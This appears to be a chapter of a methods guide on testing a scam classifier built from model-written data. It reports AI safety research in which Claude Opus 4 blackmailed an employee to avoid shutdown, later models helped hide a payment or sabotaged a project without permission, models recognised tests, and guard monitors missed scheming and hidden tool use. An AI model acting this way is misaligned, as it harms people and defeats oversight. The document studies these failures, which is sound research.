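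*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that when researchers use models to label text, even 100 human labels protect better against false findings than sophisticated model-based corrections. Finding missing cases is a different problem, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that paying for a small independent human sample can be more useful than elaborate processing of a model's output.

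Capture–recapture takes little extra work if the expert also sorts the outside examples and a sample of the dataset into kinds. Good–Turing estimation needs only the sorted drafts, and the team can use it to decide when to stop paying for more drafts. The team can leave sparse autoencoders for later unless someone already knows how to use them.

If the expert finds no missing kinds among the 200 examples, requests of missing kinds could still make up about 1.5% of what those sources produce. If ten of the examples are of missing kinds, the best estimate is 5%, and those ten show the team which kinds to add next.

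## Testing the trained model on material its generator did not write

Reading outside examples can show the scam team which kinds of scam its dataset lacks, but not how much the gaps matter. The trained classifier might still recognise a request for help recruiting money mules, because the request resembles something else in the data. To find out, the team has to test the classifier. Asking the generator for another 800 pairs is the quickest way to get a test, but the classifier will probably do well on those even if it does badly on other material.

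### Why a test from the generator gives high scores

If the same generator writes the training data and the test but never writes about recovery scams, the classifier's score won't show whether it can recognise them. Wrong labels are worse, because they raise the score of a classifier that has learned to repeat them. If the generator labels release-fee letters harmless in both sets, a classifier that correctly flags them will score lower than one that doesn't.

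Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured a closely related effect. Seven models wrote tests of mathematics and language understanding, then took their own tests and one another's. On average, a model did better on its own test than on a human-written one, by 0.10 in mathematics and 0.06 in language understanding, where 1 is the group's average score. Wrong labels accounted for 67% of the effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, and the choice of subjects and the style of writing accounted for the rest. Wrong labels are likely to inflate a classifier's score on test material from its generator too, because the classifier, though a different model, learned its labels from that generator.

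The problem gets worse when the generator also grades the answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write texts for translation, translate one another's texts and grade the results. The instructions asked for texts with varied topics, lengths and styles, but each model still ranked its own translations first. Each model placed 0.26 to 0.55 of a rank higher on its own test than on the other models' tests. When an independent program did the grading, the gain was only 0.09 to 0.24.

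A classifier trained on a model's output can do much worse on real cases. *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection* (2025) describes classifiers that learned only from model-written examples of malware and caught between 29% and 49% of real samples from one family, BankBot. At least 93% of what they flagged was malware, so someone who checked only the alarms would have thought the classifiers worked well.

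Several generators can write a better test than one. Yuan's team had models pool their topics, reword one another's questions and check one another's labels, which raised the resulting tests' correlation with human-written ones from 0.66 to 0.83. Combining generators doesn't help when all of them omit the same kind of scam. Google's NodeSyn results also suggest that a model writing test questions without a taxonomy will produce ones that few models fail.

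### Why setting aside part of the data is not enough

Many teams test on a random tenth of their own dataset. This shows whether the classifier has merely memorised its training examples. But the test items still come from the same generator, instructions and reviewers, so a *held-out test* has to come from a different source.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, using 18 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and ordinary text. It compared results on set-aside items from the training datasets with results on a whole dataset left out of training, leaving out each dataset in turn. The measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random harmful item as more suspicious than a random harmless one. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 on set-aside items and 0.912 on left-out datasets. Across four language models, the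 drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. The Llama classifier trained without HarmBench recognised only 43% of HarmBench's harmful requests.

One likely reason for the drop in accuracy is that many of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a classifier could get the label right by identifying the dataset. But accuracy also fell on datasets that contained both harmful and harmless examples, and switching off 14 features that looked like shortcuts barely changed the result. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts caused the drop. Leaving out a dataset also removes a type of attack, which would make the test harder even without any shortcuts.

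The scam team can do the same with its own sources. It could train one copy of the classifier without generator B's items and test it on them, then repeat this with the fraud investigators' items. This takes little effort, but it won't reveal a gap that all the sources share.

Public benchmarks are only a partial substitute for new material, because developers may have trained on them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard 8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. With so few new prompts, the second figure has a margin of error of about 8 points, much smaller than the 57-point drop.

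The cause is less clear. Young wrote many of the new prompts as business or research questions, expecting guards to miss them. Nearly all the new prompts were meant to be blocked, while the public set included hundreds of ordinary conversations, so a guard that approves most things would do worse on the new prompts for that reason alone. Some labels are also debatable. One prompt asks what protects against social engineering, which is a reasonable question. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove that the guards had trained on the public prompts.

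### How Anthropic filled a gap in Claude's training

*Teaching Claude Why* is the fullest public account of a developer finding a gap in its safety data and trying to fill it with model-written examples. The gap appeared in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested models as agents in fictional scenarios that gave them a reason to misbehave. In one scenario, a model could avoid being shut down by threatening to reveal an employee's affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

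Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the behaviour: safety training accidentally rewarded it, training in other skills caused it, or safety training didn't cover the situation. They largely blame the third. Because Claude 4's alignment data included so little tool use, they think the model fell back on what it had learned about AI from pretraining, including science fiction, when it worked as an agent.

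Several results fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Misconduct also fell slightly during a small-scale version of the usual training, which suggests that the usual training had not caused it.

The researchers first tried to reduce misconduct by training on scenarios like those in the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, and a judge model kept only transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. The researchers fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these transcripts, then tried other datasets. The table gives the average rate of misconduct across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

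| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| "Difficult advice" | 3 million | About 1% |

Ten thousand examples of the right behaviour in nearly the same situation had surprisingly little effect. Filtering them with Anthropic's preference model instead of the judge gave even worse results. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the preference model, like Claude, had a poor sense of how to behave in this setting. If so, the generator and its filter made correlated errors.

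For the third row, Claude wrote its responses with extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and work within established rules. These instructions were removed before training. Claude then tended to explain why it was behaving well instead of just passing up the chance to misbehave.

The "difficult advice" data is quite different from the test because the user has the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold, explains why that decision belongs to the people running the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approvals. Training on this dataset matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of test-like data, with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

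It also did better on a broader automated assessment of Claude's behaviour. Training on the test-like scenarios reduced misconduct on the original tests but, according to Kutasov and colleagues, did not improve results on the broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. The two models differ in other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

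Model-written data can therefore improve behaviour in situations it doesn't resemble. But training on data that closely resembles a test can raise the test score without correcting the wider fault, and the developer then loses its best way to detect that fault. If the scam team finds that its classifier misses recovery scams and adds 300 near-copies of the test items, its score will rise, but the team will learn very little about how the classifier handles other kinds of scam.

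### What made the generator's data work

Kutasov's team chose Claude Sonnet 4 to write the drafts instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4, because Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct they wanted to remove. Sonnet 4 was also the model they trained, so it improved by learning from its own revised answers. A model shown a good set of principles can evidently write better answers than it gives by default.

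Claude's final rewrite of each response was essential. When the researchers skipped it, misconduct was 19%, barely below the original 22%. When they skipped the revision of the users' requests instead, misconduct was 2%, which was within the margin of error. The unusual subject matter of the difficult-advice data therefore can't explain its success by itself.

The researchers still worked on the requests, because Claude's drafts followed recognisable patterns. Its imaginary users introduced themselves by name and wrote long, well-organised messages with more background than a real person would give. Many system prompts began with "You are". When Claude wrote documents for training, the researchers had to forbid names it used too often, including Chen and Sarah. The scam team's polite romance scams are a similar problem. Keeping a written list of such patterns is an easy way to reduce them.

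Another experiment changed the setting but kept the user's requests the same. The researchers took ordinary chat exercises about harmful requests, added definitions of tools, and made the system prompts longer and more varied. The tools were never useful for the request, but adding these exercises to the training mix still made performance on the agent tests improve faster, by a small but significant amount. Because the tools and the system prompts changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The result gives the scam team a reason to put some existing requests into the email-tool and agent cells of the grid, even before anyone writes new ones for those settings.

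Kutasov and colleagues note that their tests cover a limited set of situations and can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, and they caution that other developers may get different results. They don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and they don't think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating.

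A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could identify many alignment tests as tests of some kind. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 can largely distinguish tests from real use internally, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. This matters less for a scam classifier than for an assistant, but it is another reason to prefer test items from real use.

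Claude models eventually stopped blackmailing anyone in the original test, but new scenarios have since exposed other faults. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a deliberate search for situations in which current models would misbehave. In one, GPT-5.5 helped a fictional company founder hide from investors a $35,000 payment he had made to himself. In 13 of 20 runs of another, Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in a research project it objected to, though it told the team what it had done.

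The researchers searched for failures, so the rates don't show how common such behaviour is in normal use. Even a model that never sabotages anything in 20 runs of these scenarios could still have a true sabotage rate of up to about 16%, by the method Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars.

### Guard models on unfamiliar failures

Guard models can have the same trouble with situations missing from their training data. This is hard to test with a commercial guard because outsiders don't know what its developer trained it on. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained their own guards instead. Their benchmark, MOOD, has a training set of about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. It deliberately leaves out seven kinds of failure, which the test then includes.

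A judge model checked samples of the training data for the missing kinds. It usually reported them in under 1% of conversations, and most of those reports were mistakes. The researchers set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of safe conversations like those in training. The table shows the share of bad conversations that a guard based on Gemma 2 9B caught by itself and with help from two detectors of unfamiliar text.

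| Kind of failure | Guard alone | Guard and detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3% | 39.2% |

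Testing only on familiar conversations would have given a recall of 91%. The guard did fairly well on unfamiliar failures that resembled ordinary harmful chat, but it missed nearly all of those that involved tools or code.

One detector measures how surprising a conversation is to a model trained on safe ones, and the other measures how far its activations are from those of safe conversations. The detectors helped with most kinds of material, but unfamiliar text is often harmless. With the activation detector added, the guard flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's data cut this to 7.6%, so a team can correct such a mistake with few examples once someone notices it.

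Feng and colleagues also tested whether more varied training data solves the problem. For each kind of failure, they trained one guard on the original data plus the other six kinds. This guard could do better simply because one of the six was very similar to the kind being tested, so they compared it with six separate guards, each trained on the original data plus one of those kinds. They counted a conversation as caught by the six guards if any of them flagged it. If the single guard did better, the variety itself had helped.

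The guard trained on varied data did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but results were similar on most other kinds of failure. The comparison may understate the benefit of variety, because six guards that each flag 1% of safe conversations could together flag up to 6%, which makes it easier for them to catch unsafe ones. Even so, varied data didn't reliably help with every kind of failure.

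The scam team can use the same design to estimate how its classifier would handle a kind of scam nobody thought of. It trains eight copies, each without one of its eight kinds of scam, and tests each copy on the kind left out. If recall is 85% for fake jobs but 30% for recovery scams, the team can't rely on the classifier to recognise new kinds by their similarity to old ones.

### Comparing the two tests

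The team should run the finished classifier on two sets of harmful pairs, one from the generator and one from outside sources, with 400 in each. Suppose the classifier catches 384 of the generator's pairs (96%) and 324 of the outside pairs (81%). The gap is 15 points, and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 400 + 0.81 × 0.19 / 400) ≈ 0.043

or about 4 points. The true gap is therefore probably between 11 and 19 points, too large to be chance. With only 100 pairs in each set, the margin would be about 9 points. It would also be wider if a few people had written most of the outside pairs, because one person's pairs tend to succeed or fail together.

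The outside pairs may be harder, so the gap doesn't prove that the generator's blind spots caused it. To check, the team can test both sets on another company's guard model, trained on different data. If that guard catches 88% of the generator's pairs and 84% of the outside ones, greater difficulty might explain about 4 of the 15 points. The other 11 are more likely to come from the scam team's data.

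The team also needs harmless pairs from both sources, because a classifier can raise its recall by flagging everything that mentions money. False alarms on real banking questions would reveal this. The team should set a single threshold for both tests before looking at the outside results.

Next, a fraud investigator reads the 76 outside pairs that the classifier missed. Suppose the investigator finds:

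- 31 involve kinds of scam that the training data lacks or barely covers
- 25 are familiar scams in an unfamiliar style, such as a pasted chat with three words of instruction
- 12 have labels that the investigator disputes
- 8 have no obvious explanation

The first group needs new grid cells and examples from people who know those scams. The second needs rougher, more realistic wording in existing cells. For the disputed labels, the team should settle the policy before changing any data, because the classifier may have been right. If most of the misses were in the last group, a larger model or more training might help more than new data.

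After retraining, the team should check recall both on the kinds of scam it added to the training data and on kinds it did not. If recall rises from 35% to 90% on recovery scams but stays at 60% on other rare kinds, the new data has fixed one gap, as Anthropic's test-like scenarios did, without making the classifier better at recognising unfamiliar scams.

### Keeping the outside test out of training

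Once the investigator has read the 76 missed pairs and the team has written new data in response, those pairs are no longer a fair test. Neither are outside examples that the team used earlier to find gaps. The team therefore needs to divide its outside material before anyone reads it, using one part to find and fix problems and keeping the other sealed for the final test.

The team should divide the material between training and test sets by source instead of by item. If one person wrote 25 pairs, or one gang sent 40 versions of the same message, all of them belong in the same set. Otherwise the team could train on one version and test on its near-copy.

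Someone who doesn't write training data should keep the sealed part and report only the scores. Before each test, that person can also search the training data for close matches to the sealed items, using embeddings as well as exact wording. Nobody should paste those items into the generator or use them to set the threshold. Feng and colleagues followed a similar rule when they chose the weighting for combining their guards with the detectors, using only familiar data.

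Repeated testing can also make a sealed set unreliable, even if nobody sees the items. If the team trains 20 versions and keeps the one with the best outside score, part of that score is luck. With 400 pairs and a recall near 81%, the best of 20 equally good versions could look almost 4 points better than it is. The team should choose among versions using the part it has already opened and run the sealed test once, on the version it intends to release.

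A later test needs new material, such as fraud reports that arrive after the team finishes the dataset. None of those exact reports can be in the training data, and some will describe scams that didn't exist when the generator wrote its drafts. If 200 new harmful pairs become available every three months, the team can test the classifier on each batch before opening it, then use the misses to plan the next round of training data.
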